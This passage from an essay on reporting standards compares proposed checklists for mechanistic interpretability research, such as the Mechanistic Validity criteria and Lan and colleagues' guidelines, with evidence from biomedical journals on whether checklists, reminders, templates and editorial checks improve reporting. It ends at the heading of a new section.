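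Sheng and Fu recommend that authors report how they extracted the circuit, where they set the cutoff, how they scored components and broke ties, what random baseline they used, and at what level they compared circuits. Most of this would fit in a short paragraph. Without it, a reader could not tell whether models appear to share a circuit because they are similar or because of the rule for breaking ties.

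Items that call for judgement are harder to enforce. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V4 — Alternative Exclusion* requires authors to list the competing explanations they considered, address each one, and note what remains unresolved. A checker can confirm that the list exists, but judging whether it includes the right explanations takes specialists, who may well disagree. The low agreement between Lin and Liu's own coders suggests that their items on assumptions have the same weakness. Such items may still be worth including, because a reader can dispute a written answer, but an editor could not use them as a simple test for acceptance.

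Many other proposed items are conduct standards, because authors can satisfy them only by running more experiments. Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria — Layer C* lists 27 criteria, and a good number are of this kind. The minimum under its *Criterion I1 — Necessity* is that ablating the component harms the behaviour under at least two methods. *Criterion I4 — Consistency* raises this to three, which would have exposed the gap in the invented example. *Criterion E5 — Robustness* calls for at least one test beyond the original conditions, such as a new kind of prompt. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further, proposing that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data.

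Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. They want authors to publish this figure, which requires training the autoencoder several times. They also recommend evaluating every method in five ways, including a study of whether its explanations help people predict what the model will do, but concede that doing all five could be too expensive for large studies.

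Numerical thresholds bring further problems. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability*, researchers recalculate a score on 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the prompts, and a reasonable 95% interval is no more than 0.05 wide. The criterion does not specify whether a subsample may contain the same prompt twice. If it may not, the interval will be about half as wide as one from the standard bootstrap, which draws as many prompts as the original set contains and allows repeats. Two teams with identical data could therefore get different results, one passing and the other failing. A hypothetical example elsewhere on the project's site has an interval 0.12 wide even with 400 prompts. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for such measures may have no theoretical basis and will need adjusting with experience.

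Adding "or state that you did not do this" could turn most of these demands into reporting items. Mechanistic Validity already does this in places. It requires authors to flag that they did not test other training checkpoints, and to name any step they skipped in evaluating a score. The invented team would then write "one ablation method only", which is less informative than the 55% but would warn readers not to rely on the 88%. A list of 27 such admissions would be tedious to write and check, and experience at medical journals favours short lists.

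This compromise also addresses the worry that exploratory work would suffer. A researcher who notices an odd attention head and spends a week on it should be able to publish the observation without testing three ablation methods and a second family of models. Mechanistic Validity places claims in tiers that run from initial proposal to full validation, and describes a tier as the claim's current status, not a grade for the paper. Tiers are a sensible way to protect early work if reviewers treat the lowest one as publishable. If they don't, researchers will have a reason to overstate their evidence or withhold the observation.

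### Whether standards are premature

The most common objection to standards is that interpretability is too young for them. Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think the field benefited from starting without fixed rules and that nobody yet agrees on what good practice is, so they propose making the guidelines provisional.

Lan and colleagues offer tables that pair known pitfalls with checks. To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, researchers should evaluate random samples or the full dataset and report failures. Those who use activation patching should try several kinds of replacement prompt, and those who claim that a feature represents a concept should check how often it misses cases. Lan and colleagues call this advice high-level and already well known, and expect better guidelines to come from an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and small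 corrections. Anyone could propose a guideline there, and others would argue for or against it with links to evidence. Professional auditors could then use the guidelines that held up. Lan and colleagues cite the reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology as one precedent. They have not yet recruited users, and accept that the platform would not be much use without them.

They answer the objection that the field moves too fast by arguing that general methods such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular software tools. This is only partly convincing, because although activation patching has lasted, researchers' understanding of how it can go wrong has changed quickly. A checklist written in 2022 would have missed the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found and the measurements that Miller and colleagues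 made. But it could have required authors to name their ablation method, which would be just as useful now.

Lin and Liu answer the objection differently, arguing that their protocol imposes no particular theory of causation and only has authors state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. This is a good defence of disclosure in general, but a weaker one of their numbered section, given the coders' disagreement. The objection that standards are premature is therefore strong against numerical thresholds, weaker against items that rely on judgement, and very weak against asking authors to report what they did.

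Frequent revision also causes problems. An interpretability project can take months, so authors might plan their experiments under one version of the list and have to submit under another. It would also be harder to tell whether reporting had improved, because papers written under different versions are difficult to compare. A conference could reduce both problems by fixing the list for each year's submissions and leaving debate about changes to a platform like the one Lan and colleagues propose.

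### What a pass would mean

A completed checklist may reassure people more than it should. Lan and colleagues warn of this danger and want their guidelines to be "guides, not doctrines". They illustrate it with an imaginary audit of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. Over the first seven steps, the auditors check the data, the replacement prompts and the baselines, reproduce the main plots with new random seeds, and find no problems. At the eighth, they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent", so its central claim does not hold.

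A made-up example shows the flaw. Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 20% each and spreads the other 60% over irrelevant words. A patch then halves the probability of the irrelevant words relative to the two labels. Both labels rise to about 29%, so the patched component appears to promote "urgent", but the labels are still equally likely. The logit difference, which compares them directly, stays at zero. The study would have passed a checklist that ended at the seventh step. Requiring the logit difference would have exposed this error, but Mueller and colleagues warn that no choice of metric is perfect, so it could miss others.

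Lan and colleagues reply that passing an audit should increase confidence in a study without settling whether it is right. Mechanistic Validity tries to build the same caution into its results by giving no overall score and treating a claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. In the case study, the name-prediction circuit passes the tests for necessity and sufficiency, but both passes are labeled "method-conditional" because of Miller and colleagues' results. The detailed results also show which tests nobody has run.

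Even so, the headline rating is too high by the project's own rules. The case study rates the circuit "causally suggestive", one tier above "proposed", and describes it as approaching the next tier. But elsewhere Mechanistic Validity requires a confidence interval for any claim above "proposed", and the case study notes that Wang and colleagues gave none for the 87%.

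## Requiring a checklist without checking the answers

The easiest way for a journal or conference to introduce a checklist is to add a form to the submission process and not check the answers. Biomedical researchers have run randomised trials of this policy and of similarly simple measures, such as reminders to reviewers. In most of them, adherence rose by only a few percentage points, and the better trials included enough papers to rule out a large gain.

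### The trial at PLOS ONE

The largest of these trials, IICARus, took place at the open-access journal PLOS ONE. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 animal research manuscripts to the journal's usual process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. The journal told authors in the second group that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, and asked them for the page on which each item appeared. In practice, it sent one reminder and then let manuscripts through without the checklist. Nobody compared the answers with the manuscripts, and the authors, editors and reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

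The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors, who did not know which authors had received the request, scored each paper on 38 subitems. No paper reported all of them. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the request and 39.5% with it, a difference of about one subitem in 38.

Only one subitem clearly improved. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as lighting, temperature and food, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors know these details and can add them in a sentence without rethinking the experiment. Reporting on items related to bias mostly changed less. About 19% of papers in both groups reported whether outcome assessors were blinded. The share that reported on excluded animals was 12.6% without the request and 14.5% with it.

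Random assignment may be an exception. In the usual process, 29.1% of papers stated whether animals were randomly assigned to groups, compared with 41.5% when a checklist was requested. Hair and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance, but a standard calculation from their counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 20 percentage points for the difference. The main analysis could not show this difference because ARRIVE puts randomisation and blinding in the same subitem, and a paper had to report both to pass. The pass rates for that subitem were 8.3% and 10.5% in the two groups.

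Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, either a rise from 1% to 10% in the share of fully adherent papers or a rise from 30% to 50% in the share reporting a particular subitem. Detecting the subitem change required 200 papers per group, and they had more than 330. They could still have missed a gain of 5 or 10 points on any one subitem, especially because they corrected for testing 38 at once. They thought a gain that small would not have justified the extra work for authors.

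The request also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from 6 days to 9, including the time authors took to return the form. Of the 332 accepted papers in the request group, 31 never had a completed checklist, but excluding them barely changed the results, so missing forms do not explain the weak effect. Hair and colleagues suspect the effect was weak because the journal did not check the answers. They contrast their result with the improvement that *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) reported at the Nature journals, where editors were closely involved.

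### Tailored checklists, reminders and templates

Another possible explanation is that authors ignore a long, general form but would use one that fitted their study. CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials, has extensions for particular designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, built a website that combined the extensions relevant to each trial into one list. Authors revising manuscripts for 46 journals used the site, which randomly gave them either the tailored checklist and a tool for drawing a diagram of patient numbers, or the diagram tool alone. Authors given the checklist were supposed to complete it and send it to the editor.

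Revised manuscripts reported 51% of the selected items with the checklist and 47% without it. Many people had trouble with the first step, identifying the type of study. Of the 324 manuscripts in the trial, the researchers excluded 127, mostly because they did not report randomised trials. Among the remaining 197, more than a fifth of authors chose the wrong extensions.

Hopewell and colleagues had planned for 302 manuscripts, enough to detect a gain of 15 points. Exclusions left them with a smaller sample, but scores varied only half as much from paper to paper as they had assumed. The result therefore seems to be more precise than planned, although they regretted a loss of precision. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10, so the trial rules out the 15-point gain they had hoped for.

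Peer reviewers might notice what authors overlook. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which reviewers of some manuscripts received an extra email listing the ten most important and poorly reported items. The email asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. One trial covered reports of trial results at seven journals. The other covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, using items from SPIRIT, a similar guideline for protocols.

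The email made little difference in either trial. Published reports of results contained 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, and protocols contained 46.1% with it and 45.6% without it. Both trials had more papers than their plans required. The confidence intervals exclude gains above 8.0 points for reports of results and 6.3 points for protocols, both less than one item out of ten. The reports of results may have had limited room for improvement, but the protocols had plenty. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers were too busy to take on another task, or knew no more about reporting guidelines than the authors did. Reviewers may also have asked for changes that the authors didn't make.

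All these aids came after authors had written a full draft, which may be too late. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *GoodReports*, found signs of this in a pilot study of a website that recommends a checklist to authors about to submit. They compared 20 manuscripts before and after the authors completed the checklist. Only five had gained any information in the methods section, and average adherence rose from 57% to 60%. In a separate survey, 74% of the 267 people who answered the question said they had changed their manuscript after using the site. The survey reached different authors and few of them replied, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a journal that judged its checklist by surveying authors could easily overrate it.

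The same team then tried to reach authors earlier. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave some authors a Word template containing the guideline's items and others only a recommendation to use the guideline. They promised everyone expert feedback on the finished manuscript, so both groups expected someone to read their work. Of 130 authors, only 37 produced a manuscript that the team could analyse. Those with the template reported 57% of items and the others 50%. The team had wanted 206 authors, assuming the template would raise the share who reported every item from 20% to 45%. With 37, they could not tell whether the template had no effect or a large one.

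| Trial | Papers scored | Adherence without the aid | Adherence with it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues, ARRIVE checklist | 672 | 36.8% (median) | 39.5% (median) | 2.7 (not given) |
| Hopewell and colleagues, tailored checklist | 197 | 47% | 51% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, reminder, trial results | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
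| Speich and colleagues, reminder, protocols | 178 | 45.6% | 46.1% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Struthers and colleagues, template | 37 | 50% | 57% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |

All five differences favour the aid, so a small benefit is plausible. The four with intervals have a rough average of about 3 points, weighted towards the more precise trials, with an interval from just below zero to about 6. The aids were too different for this to be a proper estimate, but it gives an idea of scale. On a 20-item checklist, 3 points is little more than half an item.

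### Endorsement alone

Most journals that support a reporting guideline only mention it in their instructions to authors. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared 236 animal studies from five journals that supported ARRIVE in this way and two that did not. In 2009, the year before the guideline came out, papers in the supporting journals fully reported 55.3% of items, against 51.8% in the other two. By 2015 the figures were 60.5% and 60.2%.

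Reporting improved by 5 points in the journals that supported the ARRIVE guideline, but it improved at least as much in the journals that didn't, so the gain alone is not evidence that the support helped. With only seven journals, other differences between them could have masked a modest benefit, and authors may have followed ARRIVE on their own wherever they published. Still, the study gives no reason to expect much from adding a line to a journal's instructions.

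Researchers who apply AI to medicine have had guidelines for several years, with similar results. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, covers models that predict diagnoses or outcomes. In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025) scored 522 abstracts on such models in orthopaedic surgery, from the 18 months before the guideline was published and the 18 months after. The share reporting a confidence interval or similar measure for the model's performance went from 18.7% to 16.6%. The share reporting both the number of patients and the number of outcome events rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, which could be chance. These results suggest that publishing a guideline changes little in the short term, but they are weak evidence about its eventual effect, because Singh scored the abstracts alone and many of the later studies must have begun before the guideline existed.

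Full papers on newer AI systems also have large gaps. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of which tested large language models, against CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT for trials of AI systems. Almost every report (98.6%) stated what the AI was for. Only 23.0% fully met the item on which version of the system the researchers had used, and none fully explained how they had handled poor-quality input. The scoring was strict, since a report had to satisfy every part of an item. The version item, for example, also covered whether the version had changed during the trial.

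The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI contained 64.0% of the applicable items, against 46.6% in the rest. This gap is much bigger than in any of the randomised trials, but the authors chose whether to cite the guideline. Careful authors are probably more likely both to cite it and to report fully. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups clearly differed on only two of the 14 items.

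Some of the gaps arise because the checklist fits the technology poorly. The items on input data suit medical images that researchers collect in advance, but a chatbot's input is whatever the user types. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and only 20 of the 74 reports included one. An interpretability checklist could become outdated in the same way if it were written as though every study used, say, activation patching.

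### How completed forms come to disagree with papers

The few studies that have examined completed forms suggest that authors often claim more than the paper contains, rather than admitting what is missing. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomised trials, picked at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none of their authors had used it. For the other six, the researchers compared the form with the published paper on six core items, and found full agreement in only one trial.

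One disagreement concerned allocation concealment, the steps that keep researchers from knowing which treatment the next patient will receive. The authors had marked this item as reported. They wrote that someone had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one blindly for each participant. A reader can't tell from this how the researchers kept the order hidden, or even whether they picked the card before the tests began. The authors may well have believed they had answered the question. Blanco and colleagues think that many authors misread the items or underestimate how much detail they require, and that a completed form may falsely reassure editors.

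They also object to the words "if done" at the start of CONSORT's item on blinding, because authors may read them as permission to skip the item. A reader can't tell whether the researchers blinded nobody or forgot to report the blinding. The wording "State who was blinded, or that nobody was" would avoid the problem.

Researchers can also avoid a checklist item by marking it "not applicable". In *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023) examined 250 animal studies from 2018 with authors at Danish universities. Researchers claimed to follow ARRIVE in 18 of the studies but included a checklist in only three. In those checklists, information such as the animals' health and the researchers' assessments of their welfare was missing or marked "not relevant", though the animals' health seems relevant to any animal experiment.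 Three checklists are too few to show how common this practice is, but interpretability researchers could do the same. A team that studied one existing language model might mark an item on random seeds as not applicable, although it had used one seed to train its sparse autoencoder and another to sample its prompts. Asking for a reason beside every "not applicable" would at least make such answers easier to spot.

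Some authors say they followed a reporting guideline instead of supplying its completed checklist. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour* (Zhang, Diaz-delCastillo and colleagues, 2023) covered 181 studies that measured how rodents in pain keep close to the walls of an open space. In 22 of the studies, the authors said they had followed ARRIVE but supplied no checklist. Thirteen of these mentioned assigning animals at random, but only five explained how. Fourteen mentioned blinded assessment of outcomes, and six gave the method. By contrast, 179 of the 181 studies included a statement of compliance with animal welfare rules. Journals can evidently get authors to include a standard sentence, but that sentence may tell readers very little.

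Authors have practical reasons to rush through a checklist. Struthers and colleagues asked users who had given their checklist website a low or middling rating what was wrong with it. Of those users, 39% said the checklist was too long, 32% found it confusing, and 31% said its items were irrelevant to their work. People who see a form as a bureaucratic hurdle are likely to do only what gets them past it.

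Surgeons have had a similar experience with a checklist of conduct, which requires a team to carry out steps such as confirming the patient's identity before an operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced one. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% across 101 hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study randomised hospitals, and Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with. The eight hospitals also had research teams on site to introduce the checklist, while Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports that they were using it. Some Ontario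 teams may have ticked the boxes without properly carrying out the steps.

### What a tick is worth

The value of an unchecked answer depends on how many authors did the work and how many of the others claim that they did. Suppose that 100 teams submitting papers about sparse autoencoders must answer the question "Did you compare your scores with those from a randomised copy of the model?" Forty teams made the comparison, and all of them tick the box. Of the 60 that did not, half tick it anyway. Only 40 of the 70 ticks are true, so the probability that a team that ticked the box made the comparison is 57%, compared with 40% for all the teams.

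Every team that leaves the box empty in this example is telling the truth, so a reader can rely completely on the 30 admissions. The 70 claims are only slightly more likely than not to be true.

If a share *d* of authors did the check, and a share *f* of the rest tick the box falsely, a tick is true with probability *d* ÷ (*d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)). The table gives this probability for several invented values of *d* and *f*.

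| Authors who did the check | 10% of the rest tick falsely | 50% tick falsely | All tick falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 40% | 87% | 57% | 40% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

Ticks are least trustworthy for checks that few researchers carry out, which are often the checks that a new checklist's designers most want to encourage. If one team in ten compares its results with a randomised model and half of the others falsely claim to, fewer than one tick in five is true. Ticks for checks that most researchers already do are usually true, but readers learn little from them.

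Better wording can lead to fewer false answers. If an item says "Give the score on the randomised copy", a team that never made the comparison must leave a blank or invent a number, and many people who would tick a box carelessly would not make up a result. PLOS ONE asked for page numbers, which should work similarly, but saw little benefit, perhaps because authors knew or guessed that nobody would turn to the page.

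### Spot checks and penalties

Checking a random sample of forms could change authors' behaviour even if editors never looked at most papers. For example, an author with a deadline approaching might not have made the comparison, which would take four days. Admitting this would slightly reduce the paper's chances, which the author might consider as bad as losing three days' work. Falsely ticking the box would have no downside for the author unless someone found out.

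Suppose editors catch one false tick in ten. If they only ask for a correction, which takes five days, an author who ticks falsely loses half a day on average, less than with any other option. If they instead reject the paper, which the author considers as bad as losing 60 days' work, the average loss is six days, and the author does better to admit the omission.

A false tick stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the days lost to the penalty, exceeds the days needed for the quickest honest option, which is three in this example. Editors who only asked for corrections would therefore have to catch more than 60% of false ticks, but editors who rejected papers would need to catch only a little over 5%. They would have to check a larger share of papers than that, because a check can miss false ticks. Comparing the form with the paper will not expose a claim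 that is false in both, which would require the code or the data. If a check exposes half of the false ticks, editors would have to check 10% of papers to catch 5% of them.

If such a policy had cut false ticking from 50% to 10% in the earlier example, a tick would have been true 87% of the time instead of 57%.

How reviewers treat honest admissions also matters. Suppose that the missing experiment would take a month, and that reviewers penalize admitting the omission so heavily that it is as bad for the author as losing ten days. Editors who reject papers for false ticks would now have to catch one in six, instead of one in 20, to make honesty the better choice. A journal or conference that wants truthful forms should therefore be fairly tolerant of "we did not do this". But tolerance also weakens the incentive to do the experiment. In the example with the deadline, the author admits the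 omission and never makes the comparison, because the admission is as bad as losing three days and making the comparison would mean losing four.

Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, such as when authors thought that picking a card had answered the question about concealment. And they would be unfair where an item is ambiguous. The trained assessors at PLOS ONE agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species (kappa 0.90), but their agreement was no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. An editor who rejected papers over an item like the second would punish authors more or less at random.

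Checking even a small sample takes substantial work. A 5% sample of the 5,000 or so animal studies that PLOS ONE published each year would be 250 papers. Struthers and colleagues report that the two experts who scored manuscripts for the template trial needed, on average, at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements, after each had read and scored it. They were assessing every item in the title, methods and results, so an editor who checked two or three important items would need far less time.

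## Having editors check the answers before publication

Reporting has improved much more where an editor or trained assistant read the answers and asked authors for anything missing. The largest study of such a policy examined the Nature group of journals. From May 2013, these journals required authors of life science papers to complete a checklist and say where each answer appeared in the manuscript. The journals showed the checklist to peer reviewers, and editors monitored compliance, according to a 2019 article in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors.

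### The Nature journals before and after the checklist

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* compared 443 papers from the Nature group, about half of them submitted before the change, with 436 papers on similar subjects that other publishers released at around the same time. The main measure was the share of animal papers that covered four items: random assignment, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. A statement that the researchers had not used blinding was enough to meet the blinding criterion.

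A researcher at another institution removed names, dates and references from the files, so that assessors would not know whether a paper predated the policy. Two trained assessors scored each paper, and a third settled their disagreements. Before the scoring began, Cramond, Irvine and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *Protocol for a retrospective, controlled cohort study* that the assessors could probably still recognise a Nature journal from its typeface and layout.

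Before the change, none of the 203 animal papers in the Nature journals covered all four items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did, though Nature's editors had hoped for 80%. In the other journals, 1 of 164 papers covered all four before the change and 1 of 189 did afterwards.

Getting 80% of papers to cover all four items was a demanding target, because about 95% would have to cover each item if the items were independent. After the change, between 63% and 68% of the Nature papers covered each of random assignment, blinding and sample size, but only 58 papers (31%) reported exclusions, so at most 58 could have covered all four. Some authors may not have reported exclusions because they had excluded no animals.

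Studies of cells and tissue in laboratory dishes barely improved on the combined measure, going from 0 of 159 papers to 6 of 182. The four items came from a consensus statement on animal research, and people who work with cell cultures may have thought them irrelevant. They responded better to an item specific to their work. The share of papers reporting a recent test of the cells for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rose from 1% to 26%.

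The comparison with other publishers is weaker than it looks. The researchers matched papers by subject and date, so the comparison papers came from 198 journals, most of them very different from Nature in both selectivity and staffing. *PLOS ONE* supplied the most papers. The study can show that reporting did not improve everywhere at once, but not that the Nature journals improved more than similar journals did. Nature's staff also selected the Nature papers, though they followed a set procedure and outside researchers controlled the data and analysis.

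### More blinding, or more said about it

The same data show how much of the improvement came from authors admitting that they had not done something. The assessors first checked whether a paper said the researchers had taken a measure. If it didn't, they checked whether the paper mentioned the subject at all.

| Animal papers in the Nature journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported blinding | 8 of 198 (4%) | 42 of 184 (23%) |
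| Among the rest, said something about blinding | 3 of 182 (2%) | 73 of 132 (55%) |
| Reported calculating the sample size in advance | 4 of 196 (2%) | 27 of 182 (15%) |
| Among the rest, said something about such a calculation | 3 of 192 (2%) | 90 of 154 (58%) |

The totals for "the rest" are slightly too small because assessors sometimes mistakenly marked the follow-up question as not relevant. This hardly affects the pattern. Most papers that passed the check on blinding or sample size did so by disclosing that the researchers had not taken that measure.

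The rise from 4% to 23% doesn't show that blinding became more common, because 187 of the 198 papers from before the change didn't state whether the assessors were blinded. Some of those studies may have used blinded assessors without reporting it. If one in five of the 187 did, and none of the studies that left this out after the change did, the true rate of blinding would have been 23% in both periods.

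Between 4% and 98% of the earlier experiments used blinding, and between 23% and 60% of the later ones, depending on what was done in the experiments that didn't report it. The ranges for sample-size calculations are 2% to 98% for the earlier experiments and 15% to 51% for the later ones. The upper figures for the earlier period are not believable, but the ranges overlap enough that practice could have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

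The timing suggests that much of the change was in reporting. Authors submitted the later papers within 18 months of the announcement, and many must have designed their experiments before they heard of it. At revision, a team can still ask a colleague to rescore stored images without knowing which animal they came from, but it is too late to calculate a sample size in advance. Some of the new reports of such calculations probably describe work that authors would previously have left out of their papers, and a few may be justifications written after the experiments. Laboratory records, or interviews with the same teams about earlier and later experiments, would help separate these possibilities.

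The researchers described the improvement in experimental design as much more modest than that in transparency. Even that may overstate the improvement in design, for the reasons above. But they were right to count the admissions as progress, since readers can allow for a weakness they know about. In interpretability, the equivalent would be many more teams writing "we did not compare our scores with a randomised model", with an unknown change in how many made the comparison.

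### Nature and Cell

*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) used a closer comparison, between *Nature* and *Cell*. *Cell* is about as prestigious as *Nature* and recommended that authors report much the same information, but it did not make them complete a checklist. The study covered the first 20 eligible papers on live mammals that each journal published in 2013 and the first 20 that each published in 2015, 80 in total.

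| Share of papers that stated whether the researchers had | *Nature*, 2013 | *Nature*, 2015 | *Cell*, 2013 | *Cell*, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assigned animals at random | 15% | 85% | 5% | 0% |
| blinded the experimenters | 35% | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| calculated the sample size | 5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 20 papers, so a single paper changes a percentage by five points, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Blinding also improved at *Cell*, which had no checklist, so some of the gain at *Nature* may have happened without one.

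Here too, disclosure accounts for much of the rise. All 20 *Nature* papers from 2015 addressed blinding, but 11 reported that the researchers had not done it. The other nine reported using it, compared with at most seven in 2013, when only seven papers mentioned the subject. Han and colleagues saw the admissions as a sign that authors were answering truthfully.

The figures for *Nature* are much higher than those in the larger study, where 63% of animal papers addressed blinding after the change. The larger study also covered other journals in the group, included flies and worms, and required every animal experiment in a paper to pass. Han and colleagues gave a paper credit for information that appeared only in an earlier article it cited. They do not mention any attempt to hide the journal or the year from their assessors.

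The two studies differ on when authors completed the checklist. Cramond and colleagues say it was during revision. Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with the editors, say that *Nature* sent a manuscript to reviewers only after receiving the checklist, and asked for an updated copy with each revision. They were describing *Nature* in 2015, so the journal may have moved the requirement to an earlier stage by then, or its practice may have differed from that of the group's other journals.

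It is also unclear how strictly the editors enforced the answers, because the researchers in the larger study never saw the completed checklists. When a paper failed an item, they could not tell whether the editors had accepted an incomplete form or had read the paper and judged it good enough. Journals would need stricter editors in the first case and clearer items in the second. The study's own trained assessors agreed no more often than chance would predict on one item, which asked whether the groups being compared had similar variance. The researchers recommend testing each item on several readers before a journal adopts it.

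### A trial of an expert check

Blanco and colleagues tested editorial checks in a randomised trial at *BMJ Open*, which already required a completed CONSORT checklist with every clinical trial submitted. They included only manuscripts that came with one, so authors in both groups had filled in the same form. The groups differed in whether anyone checked the answers.

For 12 of the 24 manuscripts, a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years used the checklist to find the authors' answers on eight important items. He then wrote a short report that listed what was missing, asked for it and gave an example of an adequate answer. The editor sent this report to the authors with the peer reviews. The other 12 went through peer review as usual.

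Two senior researchers scored the revised manuscripts without knowing which had received the extra report. The average was 7.01 items out of eight with the extra report and 5.68 without it. Adjusted for the manuscripts' starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 2.58. That is a gain of about 18 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 in the trials of unchecked forms and reminders.

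The journal rejected six manuscripts, three in each group, so they had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these a final score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that an editor who rejects a badly reported trial has done well. This rule is odd because a rejected manuscript that started with two items ends with six, while one that started with five ends with three. The conclusion doesn't depend on the rule, because the difference between the groups was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised. Six of the nine in the checked group reached full marks and two more improved. Only three of the nine in the other group improved, by one or two items each.

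The effect disappears only if the three rejected manuscripts in the checked group would have stayed as they were and the three in the unchecked group would all have reached full marks. This is very unlikely, because no manuscript in the unchecked group rose to full marks during the trial. The trial has more serious limits. It involved one checker at one journal, and the assessors scored only the eight items he had asked about, so nobody knows whether authors improved or neglected the rest of the paper.

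The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. A journal that applied it to 250 papers a year would need about 360 hours, or nine weeks of one person's full-time work, unless software could do part of the reading. The trial found no sign of other drawbacks. Authors returned their revisions on time, and the journal rejected the same number of manuscripts in each group.

### Journals that check as a matter of routine

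The *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics* went further than *BMJ Open* and checked the whole of CONSORT. From June 2011 an associate editor read every clinical trial before peer review, sent the authors a list of missing or incomplete items, and read the manuscript again when it came back. *Active implementation strategy of CONSORT adherence by a dental specialty journal* (Pandis, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) compared seven trials published under this system with 20 that the journal had published between 2007 and 2009. A typical item appeared in 40% of the earlier trials. Under the new system, 33 of the 37 items appeared in all seven trials, and the remaining four concern events such as stopping a trial early, which authors usually mention only if they happened.

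Seven papers is a small sample, and because the journal chose them from 42 submissions, the editors may have picked the best-reported manuscripts as well as improving them. But reporting this complete is rare and would be hard to explain by selection alone.

The process took considerable editorial effort. In January 2014, the journal began asking authors to write their papers under 20 subheadings based on CONSORT, to improve the reporting in manuscripts as first submitted. Its editors still assessed the reporting afterwards. In *The use of tailored subheadings was successful in enhancing compliance with CONSORT*, Koletsi, Fleming and colleagues (2017) scored the reporting in 71 submissions before any editor or reviewer had commented on them. The 49 that used the subheadings averaged 87.3%, and the 22 that did not averaged 72.1%. Authors who ignored the journal's instructions were probably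 less careful in general, so the subheadings may not explain the whole difference. The scale also inflated the scores, because an item that a paper never mentioned still earned one point out of three, so a paper that reported nothing would have scored 33%.

Authors can also write something under a heading without writing enough. Even with the subheadings, only 43% of the submissions adequately explained how the researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would get.

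*Trials*, a journal that publishes many plans for future studies, has used dedicated checklist editors since 2019. Three of them, Qureshi, Gough and Loudon, report in *The SPIRIT Checklist* (2022) that they had written more than 1,800 reviews between them and often found omissions that ordinary peer reviewers had missed. One checklist item, for example, covers how the researchers would announce changes to their plan. Many authors answer "not applicable" because they don't intend to make any, but the item is about what they would do if they had to. An editor who reads the form can correct this misunderstanding in a sentence; if nobody reads it, the mistake stays. However, the journal has not measured the effect of these editors against a control group.

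### When outsiders checked instead

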